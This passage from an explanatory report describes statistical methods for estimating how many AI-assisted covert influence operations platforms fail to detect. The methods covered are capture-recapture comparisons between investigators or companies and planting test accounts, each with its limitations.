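The formula also assumes that all operations are equally easy to find. In the example with 80 careless and 20 careful operations, a second investigator with the same success rates would also find 41, including about 20 that the first had found. The estimated total would be 41 × 41 / 20, or 84, instead of 100. Together the two investigators would have found 62 and would believe that 22 were still hidden, when the real number was 38. Because careless operations are easy for everyone to find, such an estimate is usually better read as a minimum.

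The Chinese status reports mention DeepSeek and Qwen, models that operators can run on their own computers, where no AI company sees the prompts. Comparing a platform's findings with OpenAI's can therefore estimate only the number of operations that use OpenAI's models. Both companies also need to agree on what counts as one operation, since the overlap would be distorted if one company counted a network as a single operation and the other counted it as three.

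#### Planting test networks

A platform can also measure its hit rate by having one team run harmless test accounts and counting how many a second team finds. If the second team finds 60 of 100 independent test accounts, the hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. If it also finds 300 real accounts in the same period, the estimated total is 300/0.6, or 500 real accounts, of which 200 remain hidden.

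The calculation is accurate only to the extent that the test accounts resemble the real ones. If a team copies operations exposed last year, it will mostly measure how well the platform detects the mistakes those operations made. The investigators must not know which accounts are tests, and the test accounts need realistic login patterns as well as realistic posts, since platforms use both for detection. Reddit's removals in the Zurich experiment were an accidental test of this kind, but they covered only one small operation with unusual aims.

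Counting accounts can also exaggerate the precision of the estimate. If the 100 test accounts form five networks of 20, finding one account may lead investigators to the other 19, so the platform has run closer to five tests than 100. To estimate how many networks it misses, the platform would need to plant many small, unrelated ones. Members of the public who encountered these accounts would not have agreed to take part, which limits what the accounts could say and to whom. Inserting campaigns into stored data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, avoids that problem, but it cannot test whether moderators would act on a user's complaint or whether an investigator would notice a suspicious login.
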